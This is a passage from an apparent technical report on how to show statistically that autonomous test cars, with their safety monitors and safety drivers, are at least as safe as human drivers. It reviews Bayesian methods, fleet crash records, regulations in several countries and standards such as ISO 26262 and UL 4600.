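The distance also depends on what counts as a crash. Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025), in *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, calculate that an automated car in San Francisco needs only 92,355 miles without a crash that it mainly caused. Their benchmark is ride-hail drivers, who had a crash, often a minor one, every 15,414 miles. They double that distance because usually only one of the two drivers in a crash is mainly responsible. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, suspect that the ride-hail crash rate is too high, partly because the researchers who produced it may have counted some crashes twice. Uber drivers in the same city reported 15.5 crashes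 per million miles. With that benchmark and all crashes counted, the car would need about 193,000 miles without a crash.

### Starting from a prior belief

These calculations ignore everything the developer knew before the road test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use that knowledge in a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor has to supply three things:

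- **ε**, an engineering goal, such as a death rate one hundredth of the human rate.
- **θ**, the assessor's confidence, before any road testing, that the car meets this goal.
- A lower limit that no car could beat, because tyres and engines sometimes fail too.

An ordinary Bayesian calculation would also need a probability for every other possible death rate, which few assessors could justify. The conservative method considers all the ways of filling in these probabilities that fit the three inputs, and uses the one that gives the lowest confidence at the end. If nobody has died, the worst case is that the car either exactly meets its goal or only just fails to match a human driver, because a car that only just fails is the hardest to expose. With p as the human death rate, the assessor's confidence after n miles without a death is:

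Confidence = θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

Setting this to 95 per cent and solving for the distance gives:

n = ln[19(1 − θ) / θ] / (p − ε)

An assessor who starts 90 per cent confident that the car is a hundred times as safe as a human driver needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure. One who starts 10 per cent confident needs 476 million. The method reduces the driving needed only if the initial confidence is above about 50 per cent, and an assessor who starts 95 per cent confident needs no driving. The assessor's main task is therefore to justify that initial confidence.

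Zhao and colleagues suggest that this belief could rest on a relatively simple safety system, built without machine learning, that engineers can verify by established methods. The monitor in a test car is such a system, but a 90 per cent belief has to cover its sensors as well as its logic.

The required driving distance falls less for crashes than for deaths. In the worked example, even a perfect monitor leaves 2.5 crashes per million miles from false interventions and other causes. If an assessor is 90 per cent confident that the car achieves this rate, the distance it must drive without a crash falls from about 750,000 miles to 500,000. A car with this crash rate would have only a 29 per cent chance of driving that far without a crash.

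On the same formula, a single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with about 435 million for RAND's method. After a death, the worst case is that a car meeting its goal would be so close to perfect that it would almost never kill anyone, which makes the death strong evidence that the car does not meet the goal. The exact figure depends on the lower limit for the death rate, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death in a million billion miles.

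### When trips are not independent

Both methods assume that miles are independent, so that a failure on one does not change the chance of a failure on the next. But heavy rain could cause several errors in a row, and a tired safety driver could miss more than one on the same evening. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, add an input, φ, which is the assessor's probability that a failure on one mile makes a failure on the next more likely.

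With even a small doubt (φ above zero), confidence rises at first as clean miles accumulate, then levels off and eventually falls. A very long clean record could mean that the car is safe, that the test routes were unusually easy, or that nobody noticed the failures. More clean miles of the same kind cannot distinguish between these explanations.

For a system that might be perfect, the highest confidence an assessor can reach is roughly θ / (θ + φ), where θ is the initial confidence and φ is the doubt about independence. If θ is 90 per cent and φ is 5 per cent, the limit is 94.7 per cent, so the assessor never reaches 95 per cent however far the system drives. A car's software cannot be perfect, so the confidence it can reach is lower still. A few isolated failures can help in the long run, because they show that failures do not only come in clusters, but each one also adds a great deal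 to the driving required. Varying the routes, weather, drivers and times of day should reduce the doubt about independence more than repeating the same trips.

### What supervised fleets have recorded

Few companies publish both the crashes and the mileage of cars with a person watching. The table gives the three records that make it possible to calculate a crash rate: *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), Chen and Shladover, and Tesla's federal crash reports as described by Fortune (2026).

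| Fleet | Miles | Person watching | Crashes per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, Phoenix area, 2019 | 6.1 million | Trained safety driver | 3.1 (any contact) | None |
| Four companies, San Francisco, 2019 to 2022 | 9.2 million | Trained safety driver | 15.7 | 15.5 (Uber drivers) |
| Tesla robotaxis, Austin, June 2025 to January 2026 | About 0.8 million | Attendant who can stop the car | 17.5 | 4.4 or 2.0 |

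With a safety driver aboard, Waymo's cars had 19 contacts in 6.1 million miles, including ones as minor as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. In at least 13, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo. Schwall and colleagues, who worked for the company, gave no human crash rate for comparison, but the IIHS study later found 4.63 police-reported crashes per million miles among human drivers in Phoenix. We can be 95 per cent confident that Waymo's rate was below about 4.6 contacts per million miles. So the supervised cars probably did better than the average driver, even though their count includes every minor contact and the human count includes only police-reported crashes. This is the best published evidence for a car with a safety driver, although the two sets of data come from different years, and Waymo's cars avoided heavy rain and roads with limits above 45 mph.

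The company also estimated what would have happened without the safety drivers. For each takeover, it ran the software version that had been driving on the recorded sensor data and let the software continue the drive in simulation. If the simulated car crossed another road user's path, the company used a model of human reactions to estimate whether that person would have braked or swerved in time. More than 99.9 per cent of takeovers would have ended without contact, and 27 would have ended in contact. Without safety drivers, the cars would therefore have had 46 contacts, or 7.5 per million miles, instead of 19.

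That estimate depends on the model, which gave each simulated person a single fixed reaction, whereas real people vary. As a rough check, driverless Waymo cars in the IIHS data had 7.45 contacts per million miles, which is close to the estimate. The cities and software were different, so the match may be partly luck.

The San Francisco comparison is less favourable. Chen and Shladover counted 145 crashes of supervised cars from Waymo, Cruise, Lyft and Zoox, and the rate was almost the same as for Uber drivers in the city. With 145 crashes, the true rate could be from 14 per cent below the Uber rate to 19 per cent above it. About 16 per cent of the supervised cars' crashes involved a reported injury, compared with 24 per cent of Uber's, but the companies' reports often mention injuries only to people in the test car. Crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and scooter riders were 23 per cent more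 frequent per mile for the supervised cars, but there were only 11 of them.

Several flaws make this comparison uncertain. Uber drivers may not report every minor crash, which would make the test cars look worse. Ride-hail drivers also tend to be younger and work longer hours, so matching their safety record is a lower standard than matching the average driver's. The Uber figures come from 2020, an unusual year for traffic, and the test-car figures combine companies whose software was at different stages. The four companies together drove 9.2 million miles in three years. At that pace, they would need about 30 years to drive the 95 million miles in the worked example.

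### Tesla's figures

In Tesla's first robotaxis in Austin, the person watching, whom Tesla calls a "safety monitor", usually sat in the passenger seat. TechSpot describes a kill switch for this person to use if the car fails to respond properly. By mid-January 2026 the fleet had reported 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) compares this crash rate with two others. It is four times Tesla's figure for its ordinary drivers, one minor collision per 229,000 miles, and nearly nine times the rate of one crash per 500,000 miles that EVXL attributes to NHTSA.

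These ratios probably overstate the problem, because the 14 crashes may include minor contacts that a human driver would not report. If 22 per cent of them were reportable, as in the IIHS study, about three would count, or 3.9 per million miles, close to the human rate of 4.06. Three crashes are too few to show whether the cars were safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

Tesla began removing the attendants in January 2026. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) says that in July the company reported no "notable" incident in more than 380,000 miles without them. Even with no crashes of any kind, that distance would show only that the rate was below about 7.9 per million miles, almost twice the human rate, and there had in fact been crashes. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter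 critical of Tesla, counts three driverless crashes a month in federal reports from May to July, nine in August and six in September, a total of 24 in nearly 2 million miles, or about 12 per million. Another 19 crashes happened with an attendant aboard, two of which involved injuries.

Tesla also tests the Cybercab, a car designed as a robotaxi. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports eight crashes in the two months after its launch in Austin. The two crashes with reported injuries happened during high-speed trials with a test driver. Four others happened in driverless taxi service, with the Cybercabs moving at no more than about 8 km/h. Without the mileage of the high-speed trials, nobody can tell whether two injury crashes is a high number.

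By far the longest supervised record comes from Tesla owners using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a consumer system that drives while the owner watches. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports Tesla's count of 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles in the United States and Canada. These owners are not trained safety drivers, so this is not a record of the combined system, but it shows how much the choice of comparison can affect the result.

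Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) note in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* that Tesla's claim to be about seven times as safe is based on a comparison with the average American car. Compared with manually driven Teslas with the safety features on, the figure is 1.7. Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of studies supporting its requests for regulatory exemptions, reports 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions than in manually driven Teslas, depending on road type. According to EVwire, a European estimate fell from 5.2 to 4.1 times as safe when the distance driven grew from 65 million to 102 million km.

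The comparison with manually driven Teslas is fairer, because it is close to comparing arrangement C with arrangement B. But drivers choose when to use FSD and can switch it off when the road gets difficult, so the two sets of miles may not be equally hard. Two senators pointed out in a letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) that Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of it. The federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If an owner takes over from a dangerous manoeuvre ten seconds before a crash, Tesla does not count the crash against FSD.

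The senators also object that Tesla compared crashes that set off its airbags with a broader federal category, crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed. A severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman dismissed the company's November 2025 report as "marketing puffery".

Federal reports cannot settle the dispute, because companies do not have to include their mileage. Motorhead found that reported airbag crashes with Tesla's driver assistance on rose by 186 per cent off the highway and 160 per cent on it, to a total of 950 in the first nine months of 2026. It argues that these crashes grew faster than the miles driven. Part of the increase may come from driving on harder roads, since the share of miles driven off the highway rose from 36 to 42 per cent.

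### What these records leave out

None of these records shows how well an independent monitor worked. Schwall and colleagues count the driver's takeovers but not interventions by a separate monitor, and the San Francisco crash reports describe damage, weather and manoeuvres. Zhao and colleagues write that manufacturers widely use safety subsystems, so some of these cars may have had one.

Tesla's system is a single neural network that turns camera images into driving commands. Nebot and Berrio Perez contrast it with a design by the chipmaker Nvidia, in which a separate evaluator switches to conventional, rule-based driving software when confidence in the network drops. Tesla's cars do at least have automatic emergency braking while FSD is on, since Tesla counts how often it acts. But FSD and the braking system both rely on cameras, so something the cameras miss can affect both.

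A clean record with a safety driver does not show that the software is safe alone, because the driver may have prevented crashes. In the worked example, the car has 3.5 crashes per million miles with the driver and 12.5 without. Cruise may be a real example. Its driverless cars in San Francisco had 44 crashes in about 727,000 miles, or 61 per million, almost four times the pooled rate for the four companies' supervised cars. Stricter reporting rules for driverless cars may explain some of the difference, and the supervised rate is not for Cruise alone. But Waymo's driverless cars had only 14.1 crashes per million miles in the same study, so the pooled supervised rate was a poor guide to how each company's cars would perform without a driver.

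Driverless records have the opposite problem, because companies normally remove the driver only once they consider the software good enough, whereas a test car may run a version that is only weeks old and full of faults. A driverless record also contains no takeovers, so it cannot show how often a safety driver misses an error or makes a situation worse. In San Francisco, 26 of the 145 supervised crashes happened just after the automation was switched off. It is unclear from the crash reports whether a better takeover would have prevented those 26.

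### When old miles count for a new version

All the distances so far assume the car does not change. A developer who updates the software every few weeks will never drive 95 million miles with one version, so the question is how many miles from the old version can count for the new one.

If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, all of them can. But certainty is rare, so Zhao and colleagues extend their method with a probability φ that the new version is at least as safe as the old. (This φ is separate from the doubt about independence.) The worst case now has three possibilities:

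- Both versions meet the engineering goal. This has probability φ + θ − 1.
- Both versions only just fail to match a human driver. This has probability 1 − θ.
- The old version was almost perfect, but the new one only just fails. This has probability 1 − φ.

Miles without a death in the old version make the second possibility less likely, but only miles in the new version can make the third less likely. In the next table, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that it is as safe as a human driver.

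| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

A doubt of 1 per cent requires 19 million miles of driving. With a doubt of 80 per cent, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, despite the old one's record. This is because the assessor strongly believed that the old version was a hundred times as safe as a human driver, but has only a weaker belief about the new version. If the same verification supports both versions, it is better to apply the strong belief to the new version directly.

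Driving the old version further eventually weakens the case for the new one. As the old version's clean record grows, it becomes more likely that it was exceptionally good, which is little evidence that its successor is too. By the same formula, an assessor with 90 per cent initial confidence has to be about 96 per cent sure that the new version is no worse before old miles alone can be enough. Salako and Zhao trace this line of work to Littlewood and colleagues (2020), who studied both replacing a system with one thought to be no worse and moving the same system to a new environment. The mathematics is the same for both, so if a company moves its test car to another city, doubt about whether the car is as safe there weakens its case in the same way.

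For a test car, the belief has to be about the combined system, not just the software. Terrosi and colleagues found that a software version that makes fewer errors can make the monitor less effective. It can probably make the safety driver less effective too, according to *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020). Better results in simulation are therefore not enough to make an assessor 99 per cent sure. The case for counting miles driven before an update is strongest when the update is small, the monitor and its settings are the same, the drivers work under the same rules, and tests show that neither monitor nor driver misses more of the new version's errors.

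Another way to deal with updates is to fit a curve to the falling number of takeovers and extend it. Jäger and colleagues tried this with Waymo's test cars in San Francisco. Takeovers caused by software problems rose and then fell after about six months, a pattern that the standard model could not fit. Takeovers caused by perception problems did not decline, and became more frequent in cars that had driven more than about 18,000 miles. The public data do not identify software versions, so nobody outside the company can tell which update caused which change. Zhao and colleagues consider such curves useful for planning tests but not for deciding whether a car is safe.

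### Building confidence in phases

A company might avoid the long wait by driving a short distance, gaining a little confidence, putting more cars on the road and repeating the process. Philip Koopman objects that such schemes will not work as people hope, and that using driverless testing to establish safety is itself unsafe.

The sample-size formula supports him. If a new version drives 10,000 miles without a crash, this shows with 95 per cent confidence only that it has fewer than 300 crashes per million miles, which is 75 times the benchmark in the worked example. If the company then allows 100,000 miles, that version could cause up to 30 crashes without contradicting the evidence from the first phase. With a rule to stop after the first crash, a car that bad would probably stop within a few thousand miles. Phases therefore limit the harm from a very dangerous car, but they reveal little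 about one that is only somewhat worse than a human driver. Each update also weakens the evidence from earlier phases.

A safety driver makes the early phases much less dangerous, but a record built that way cannot justify removing the driver.

### Testing the protections with planted faults

Planting faults can shorten the process, because dangerous errors are much more common than crashes, and counting crashes would take tens of millions of miles. In the worked example, at most 1.5 of every 1,000 errors may get past both the monitor and the driver. A developer could stage about 2,000 representative errors on a closed track with both protections working. If the monitor and driver between them corrected every one, the developer could be 95 per cent confident that the joint miss rate is within the limit, without assuming that the two fail independently.

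Testing the monitor and the driver separately seems to need even fewer trials, but the driver has to be tested on errors that the monitor misses. About 370 corrections in a row would show that the monitor misses no more than 1 per cent of errors, and 23 would show that the driver misses no more than 15 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence in both results together. If the monitor misses 1 per cent of errors, it would take about 2,300 errors to find 23 for the driver. The practical solution is to run thousands of errors through the monitor in simulation, collect the ones it misses and stage those for the drivers.

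This approach also works better with updates. The developer collects the new version's errors, runs them through the unchanged monitor and checks how many it misses and of what kind. The earlier driver results can still count if the misses are like those the drivers have already practised on, but the drivers need another test if the misses are of a new kind. The developer must also remeasure how often the software makes dangerous errors. At a rate of 1,000 per million miles, 100,000 miles of supervised driving would give about 100 errors, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20 per cent.

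Planting faults in the software doesn't measure crashes from false interventions, which happen when the software has done nothing wrong. The developer would need to drive about 6 million miles without such a crash to show that they happen fewer than 0.5 times per million miles. Those miles are as hard to carry over to a new version as any others, because a version that drives differently can trigger the monitor more often or at worse moments. The task is easier if the monitor brakes gently, because the developer can show on a track that most false interventions leave the following driver enough room to stop.

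## How the combined system can be certified

Companies and authorities already approve parts of a road test, but none of the approvals described below includes a claim that the software, monitor and safety driver together are at least as safe as an unassisted human driver. An authority that wanted to certify this would have to combine several approvals and add a comparison with human drivers.

### What each approval asserts

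| What is approved | What the approval asserts | Who usually signs |
|---|---|---|
| A component, such as the monitor | Engineers developed it to a stated standard, and it works if certain assumptions hold | The developer, often with an outside assessor |
| A vehicle | The base car is legal, and the added equipment does not stop a person from controlling it | A vehicle authority (in the US, the carmaker certifies the base car itself) |
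| A person | The safety driver has a licence and has completed the training | The employer |
| A test programme | The company may test on certain conditions | A state or national authority |
| A software version | It is ready for the next stage of testing | The developer |

These approvals can all be correct and still leave a gap. An assessor might approve the monitor on the assumption that the driver deals with sensor failures, while the employer trains the driver to expect the monitor to brake for pedestrians. Neither approval then covers a pedestrian whom the sensors miss in the dark.

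It also matters who signs the certification. Under the rules that California replaced in 2026, the manufacturer certified to the state that its own test driver was competent, according to California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). The company that wanted to run the test therefore vouched for one of the test's main protections.

Companies seldom publish how they approve a software version, but *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (Loba, Graubohm and Maurer, 2024) describes the process for four prototypes in a German research project. The process had five stages, from manual driving at about 5 km/h to a public demonstration on a test track. At each stage, developers documented and released their own components, safety engineers checked them against the safety requirements, and an outside certification agency recommended for or against release. A committee then decided. For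 the final stage, it had about 700 pages to read on each prototype.

Loba and colleagues warn that the agency's recommendation should not be the only reason for a release. They also gave no safety credit to experimental protections, such as a function that brings the car to a safe halt, and treated them as possible causes of failure. A developer whose monitor is still under development should treat it the same way.

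### How Luxembourg approved RoboCar

*RoboCar* (Testouri, Elghazaly and Frank, 2024) describes how a small university team got permission to test on public roads. The car was a 2018 Kia Soul with added sensors, a computer and the team's own driving software. The team applied to Luxembourg's transport department in two steps.

The first was an authorisation for scientific trials, which named the roads. The second, an experimental registration card for the car, took far more work. The Kia already had European type approval, so the team did not have to prove that the whole car was safe. It had to show that the new equipment worked correctly and did not interfere with the car's other controls. Above all, it had to show that the safety driver could regain control without endangering anyone if the software misbehaved. The team hired a specialised company to certify the takeover system, train the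 driver and advise on the test procedure.

The car then drove a loop of about 3 km in Luxembourg City at no more than 40 km/h. It was not allowed to leave its lane, so it had to stop for anything that blocked the way. It kept its distance using the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The team chose deliberately cautious settings, assuming that the Kia would brake at only 1.5 m/s² while the car in front could brake at 9 m/s². With both cars at 40 km/h, this required a gap of about 50 metres. If the team had assumed that the Kia would brake at 6 m/s², the gap would have been about 15 metres and the safety driver would have had much less time to react.

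The safety driver intervened once, when the car drifted and might have scraped the pavement. About three seconds later the software was driving again.

Luxembourg's approval is mainly evidence that the driver could take over. It doesn't show how often the driver would notice a mistake. A single 3 km loop without a crash is also statistically consistent with a crash every kilometre. Testouri and colleagues included a check that can disengage the software if the sensor data look unreliable or the steering moves too fast, but it runs in the same computer process as the rest of the driving software, so one failure could stop both.

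Relying on the driver in this way is reasonable for a slow car on a short, familiar route. The argument gets weaker as the car goes faster or the software improves.

### What the law requires in late 2026

California has some of the most demanding rules. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* prohibits driving in autonomous mode on public roads except as state law and regulations permit. To get a permit, a manufacturer must now submit a safety case that covers at least 14 areas. The law firm Covington explains in *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) that the state will evaluate the substance of the safety case and may bring in outside experts.

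The state must approve a testing application that is "sufficient" and meets all the requirements, but the state decides what is sufficient. It can revoke a permit if testing poses an "unreasonable risk", a term that, according to Covington, the rules do not define. A developer could use the human benchmark to argue that its risk is reasonable, but "unreasonable risk" is not the same standard as "at least as safe as a human driver".

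The required mileage is a useful minimum of experience, but it is weak evidence of safety and cannot fill this gap. Driving 50,000 miles with a safety driver and no crash shows only, with 95 per cent confidence, that a car has fewer than 60 crashes per million miles, which is 15 times the human rate in the worked example. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles in each phase, which would lower that limit to 6.

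Other parts of the rules are more useful for certification. The California DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions, so it has options between full approval and a ban. Companies must report system failures, hard braking and miles driven. They also need a modified permit for any of seven kinds of change, from a new level of automation to different days of operation.

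California's rules for autonomous trucks may not last. Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits to test the trucks in August 2026, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026). Days earlier, the Teamsters union had sued the state over the new rules (*Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*, CBS News, 2026).

The US government has no equivalent permit for a test with a safety driver. Companies must report certain crashes, and their cars must meet federal vehicle standards. Covington notes that publishing a safety self-assessment is voluntary and that NHTSA neither approves nor comments on it. NTSB found that Uber broke none of the vehicle standards when it switched off the emergency braking on the Volvo in the Tempe crash, because no standard required the car to have it.

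Britain does not require a permit for a road test. The government's trialling code calls for a driver or operator who is ready, able and willing to take control, a roadworthy vehicle and insurance. Zenzic's *Safety Case Framework* (2021), guidance from the body that coordinates British test sites, explains how to review the safety case for such a trial. If the safety driver is the main protection, the developer has to prove that the driver's overrides, such as an emergency cut-out button, work reliably, but does not have to prove that the driving software is safe.

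Zenzic's reasoning is the same as Luxembourg's, but it also wants evidence that the driver can intervene in time. In one example, a developer injects steering faults on a test track and finds that drivers cannot always correct them before the car would enter the oncoming lane of a particular narrow road. The developer then can't rely on the driver to correct these faults on that road, and has to change the route, have the driver steer that section by hand or keep oncoming traffic away. The risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which depends on what more the developer could reasonably do, so a trial could meet this standard and still be more dangerous than ordinary driving.

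Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a human benchmark, the careful and competent driver, but applies it to the finished self-driving car, not to a car with a safety driver. Under the Act, a car drives "autonomously" only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention, which is a safety driver's job. In 2025 the government was planning to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

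To test on public roads in Germany, a developer needs a testing permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority, and a reliable person must supervise the car throughout the test. The authority can attach safety conditions to the permit at any time. Loba and colleagues distinguish this permit from a company's own decision to release a prototype, which is also required.

UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers production cars that steer and control their speed while an ordinary driver supervises. Authorities approve each vehicle type, including how it checks that the driver is paying attention. Of these laws, it comes closest to approving software and a supervising person together. However, it was written for finished consumer systems, so it has no provisions for a trained safety driver or for software that changes every few weeks.

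### What became of the recommendations after Tempe

The NTSB made six recommendations after the Tempe crash. Its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists the outcomes of two, and NHTSA answered another two by letter.

| Addressed to | Recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require a safety self-assessment from anyone testing on public roads | Declined in March 2020 |
| NHTSA | Evaluate these assessments, including how companies monitor their drivers | Declined in March 2020 |
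| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive drivers | No closure listed |
| Arizona | Have a group of experts review applications before granting permits | No closure listed |
| The association of state motor vehicle administrators | Tell other states about the crash and encourage them to do the same | Closed in December 2020 |
| Uber | Complete a safety management system | Closed in April 2024, after another developer had bought the unit |

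In its letter, NHTSA (2020) argued that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such assessments, and that voluntary disclosure was the quickest way to improve transparency and safety. It promised to reconsider once there was more agreement. In December 2020 it requested public comment on a possible safety framework, and NTSB (2021) responded. But NTSB still reports that no federal rules require companies to manage the risks of road tests.

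NHTSA was right that nobody had a reliable way to score a self-assessment, but a reviewer can ask without a score whether the emergency braking stays on while the software drives, and whether anyone watches the recordings of the drivers. Asking those two questions before the Tempe crash would have exposed serious weaknesses, although they are easier to think of in hindsight. NTSB made a similar argument at the time, that a framework for testing was attainable even though standards for a finished automated car would be complex.

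Pennsylvania provides some evidence that reviews have an effect. By 2019 six companies had applied to test there, and the state asked all six for more documents or explanations before granting a permit. But NTSB pointed out that no comprehensive study had measured whether such rules make testing safer. California's mandatory safety case is close to what the investigators wanted from NHTSA, but it applies only in that state.

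### Dividing a strict requirement between software and monitor

An authority that reviews a safety case needs a way to judge the monitor. The most established method comes from ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people can control it. These ratings determine the hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which ranges from A (least strict) to D (strictest).

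The standard lets engineers divide a requirement between two parts of a system. Stahl and colleagues use this to justify their race-car monitor:

1. A dangerous path could kill someone, so the requirement to avoid one is ASIL D.
2. The planning software is too complex and changes too often to meet ASIL D, so engineers assign the requirement to the monitor.
3. They show that the monitor is independent, meaning that no failure of the planner can disable it or get past it.
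4. They verify the monitor to ASIL D. The planner can then change without a new approval, because the monitor checks every path.

This works well for planning errors but much less well for perception errors, because the monitor uses the same perception data as the planner. Whatever supplies that data must be as trustworthy as the monitor. With this division, the planner does not have to meet the strict requirement, but the perception software does, and that software is often the part that relies most on machine learning.

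ISO 26262 also deals only with malfunctions, and a camera that misses a pedestrian on a dark road may be working as designed. For ASIL D, the standard's target for random hardware failures is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. The monitor in the worked example misses a dangerous error about every 4,000 hours, which is 25,000 times as often. Its hardware could still meet the ASIL D target, because a miss by working hardware does not count as a hardware failure. An ASIL D certificate is therefore good evidence that the monitor will work as specified, but poor evidence of how often it will miss dangerous errors.

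### Whether a person can be one of the parts

A developer might want to divide the requirement again and assign part of it to the safety driver. ISO 26262 does not provide for this. It assigns requirements to hardware and software and prescribes methods for designing and testing them, but no such methods exist for ensuring that a person meets ASIL B.

Engineers also already account for the driver when they rate a hazard. They can give it a lower ASIL if nearly all drivers could control it. Counting the driver again as a protection would use the same evidence twice.

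The rating is too coarse for a road test. Apart from the grade for hazards that practically anyone can control, its best grade requires that at least 99 per cent of drivers can avoid harm. If a safety driver without a monitor corrected 99 per cent of the 1,000 dangerous errors in the worked example, 10 would still end in a crash, more than twice the human benchmark. The rating is also based on a driver who is fit to drive, but a safety driver's main weakness is that attention fades when the software rarely fails.

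A safety case should therefore treat the driver as a separate protection with a measured miss rate. A measured rate is less convenient than an ASIL because the developer has to measure it again when the errors or the working conditions change.

### What ISO 21448 and UL 4600 add

ISO 21448 covers the hazards that ISO 26262 leaves out, those that arise when everything works as designed. It classifies situations by whether they are safe for the car and whether the developer knows about them. Testing should reveal unknown dangers so that engineers can fix them. Zenzic points out that tests drawn from a database of scenarios will not reveal dangers that are missing from the database.

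A test car needs a joint analysis of the driving software and the monitor. Separate analyses could each list failure to detect an unlit pedestrian as a rare weakness without anyone noticing that the software and the monitor would fail at the same time.

UL 4600 is a standard for the whole safety case. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) explains how to attach performance indicators to a safety case's claims. The evidence for a claim usually exists before the assessment, whereas an indicator can show later that the claim may be false. Crashes are one indicator, but they are rare. Developers can measure others much earlier, such as how often perception fails. If an indicator exceeds its limit, the company may have to ground its fleet until it has found the cause and corrected the car or the safety argument.

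Wagner and Carlan also want developers to update the safety case after every change that affects safety, since an outdated one gives a false sense of security. Such updating suits experimental software. But UL 4600 focuses on finished Level 4 and 5 cars, and in 2019 the NTSB did not expect it to contain comprehensive guidance for road tests. A developer can use the standard's method but has to work out its own claims about the safety driver.

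*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan et al., 2025) argues that all these standards focus too much on the vehicle and too little on how it behaves in traffic. It proposes two tests that an outside body could run. One is like a driving test, with 14 set scenarios. The other puts the software into simulated traffic where dangerous situations occur more often than usual, then corrects for this to estimate the crash rate in normal traffic.

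They tried both on Autoware, a free driving system, in simulation. It passed at most eight of the 14 scenarios and had about 3,010 crashes per million miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate they used. This crash rate is for the software alone, but an assessor could use it as the error rate needed to evaluate the combined system. If the monitor and driver in the worked example were protecting this software, they would fail to prevent about three crashes per million miles. Adding the 2.5 from other causes would bring the total to 5.5, worse than the benchmark of 4. An authority that trusted the simulation could therefore refuse the test before the car reached the road.

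### The precedent of aircraft collision avoidance

Aviation authorities have already approved a safety system whose benefit depends on a person's response. Airliners carry a device that tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision seems likely. In most aircraft, the pilots must then fly the manoeuvre themselves.

Assessors simulate a large number of close encounters between aircraft, first without the system and then with it. The main result is a risk ratio:

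Risk ratio = collisions with the system / collisions without it

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets limits for this ratio. The limit is 0.18 if the other aircraft does not have the system, 0.04 if both aircraft have it and both crews respond, and 0.32 if the other aircraft has it but its crew does not respond. The last case is worse than the first, probably because the two systems coordinate their advice, so the advice to one crew is chosen to fit a manoeuvre that the other crew does not make.

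These limits assume that the pilots of the first aircraft respond as trained. Assessors can also include pilots who don't. If 10 per cent ignore the advice and their risk stays the same as without the system, a ratio of 0.18 rises to 0.26:

(0.9 × 0.18) + (0.1 × 1) = 0.262

Assessors also count the collisions that the system failed to prevent separately from those it caused, for instance by telling an aircraft that would have passed safely below another to climb into its path. The collisions it caused correspond to crashes from false interventions in a test car. A single total could hide collisions caused by the system, because a system that prevents many collisions can cause some and still have a good ratio.

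A mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 showed why it must be clear which instruction takes priority. The collision avoidance system told one crew to climb while an air traffic controller told them to descend. That crew followed the controller, the other aircraft descended as its own system advised, and all 71 people aboard both aircraft died. The rules now make clear that pilots should follow the system in such a conflict. Volvo and Uber similarly had to decide which of their two braking systems would take priority.

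An assessor of a test car could adopt most of this method, including the simulated encounters, the unresponsive person and the separate count of crashes caused by the protection. However, the risk ratio has to use an unassisted human driver as its baseline, instead of the same car without its protections. An aircraft without collision avoidance still has trained pilots and usually a controller, whereas a test car without its protections has only unfinished software. In the worked example, the monitor and driver reduce about 1,002 crashes per million miles to 3.5, a risk ratio of 0.0035 against the unprotected car. If the driver misses 40 per cent of the errors that get past the monitor, that ratio rises to 0.0065, which is still well within ICAO's limits, but the car has 6.5 crashes per million miles, compared with 4 for a human driver. Against the human driver, the two ratios are 0.88 and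 1.6, and the car passes only if the ratio is no higher than 1.

### A model safety case

The next table sets out a safety case for the combined system. Its numbers come from the worked example, and a real developer would have to replace them.

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope: the car tests only on named roads and at stated speeds, in stated weather and light | Route survey, and a lock that prevents the software from driving elsewhere | The software drives outside these conditions | New route, speed or season |
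| Benchmark: unassisted drivers have 4 crashes per million miles in these conditions | Crash and mileage data for similar roads, with the same definition of a crash | The human data come from harder roads or count more minor crashes | New data or a new route |
| Monitor: it misses at most 1% of dangerous errors | Verification of its logic, and replays of errors made by the current software | A higher miss rate, or a sensor failure that affects software and monitor together | New software version, sensor or monitor setting |
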